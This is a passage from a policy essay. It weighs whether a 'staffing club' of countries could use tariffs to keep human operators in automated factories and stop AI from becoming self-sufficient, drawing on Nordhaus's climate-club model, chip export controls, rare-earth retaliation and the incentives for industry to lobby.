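A climate club does some good with every ton of carbon its members avoid emitting, but a staffing club, like a convention, would lose most of its value if AI became self-sufficient in one large country outside it. Nordhaus noted that his model had no threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic, and that such a threshold would raise different problems.

In his simulations, the United States joined in 70% of the cases with a tariff, and China in 63%. These results don't account for retaliation, though both countries could retaliate. China accounts for nearly a third of the world's manufacturing. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which are used in the magnets in electric motors. Club members would need those motors for their cranes and pumps.

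Cutting off an outsider completely might make matters worse. A country that can't buy chips or machine tools abroad has a strong reason to make them at home, and self-sufficient AI would need a complete domestic supply chain. After the United States began restricting chip exports to China in 2022, China put about $47 billion into a new state fund for its chip industry. Under a moderate tariff, the outsider would still buy some of its parts from staffed factories. The club could keep the threat of a ban in reserve, but imposing the ban would eventually end the dependence that made it effective.

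The countries most likely to found a club could also gain a lot from automating. South Korea already has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, and Japan is short of workers. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, a government gains one point by defecting while its partner complies, so a trade penalty of more than one point would make compliance the better choice. If a labour shortage adds a gain of *a*, the penalty must exceed 1 + *a*. But if the members all defect together, nobody is left to impose the tariff. They could also stay in the club and agree to lower its standard, which would look much less like defection.

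Some companies would want to keep the club going. A manufacturer that must employ operators faces cheaper foreign rivals, and a tariff would protect it in its home market. This would give it a reason to lobby for the tariff and to support the mandate, which it otherwise would not. Support would be weakest among large exporters, such as chipmakers, because they would still face competitors that do not employ operators in every market outside the club.
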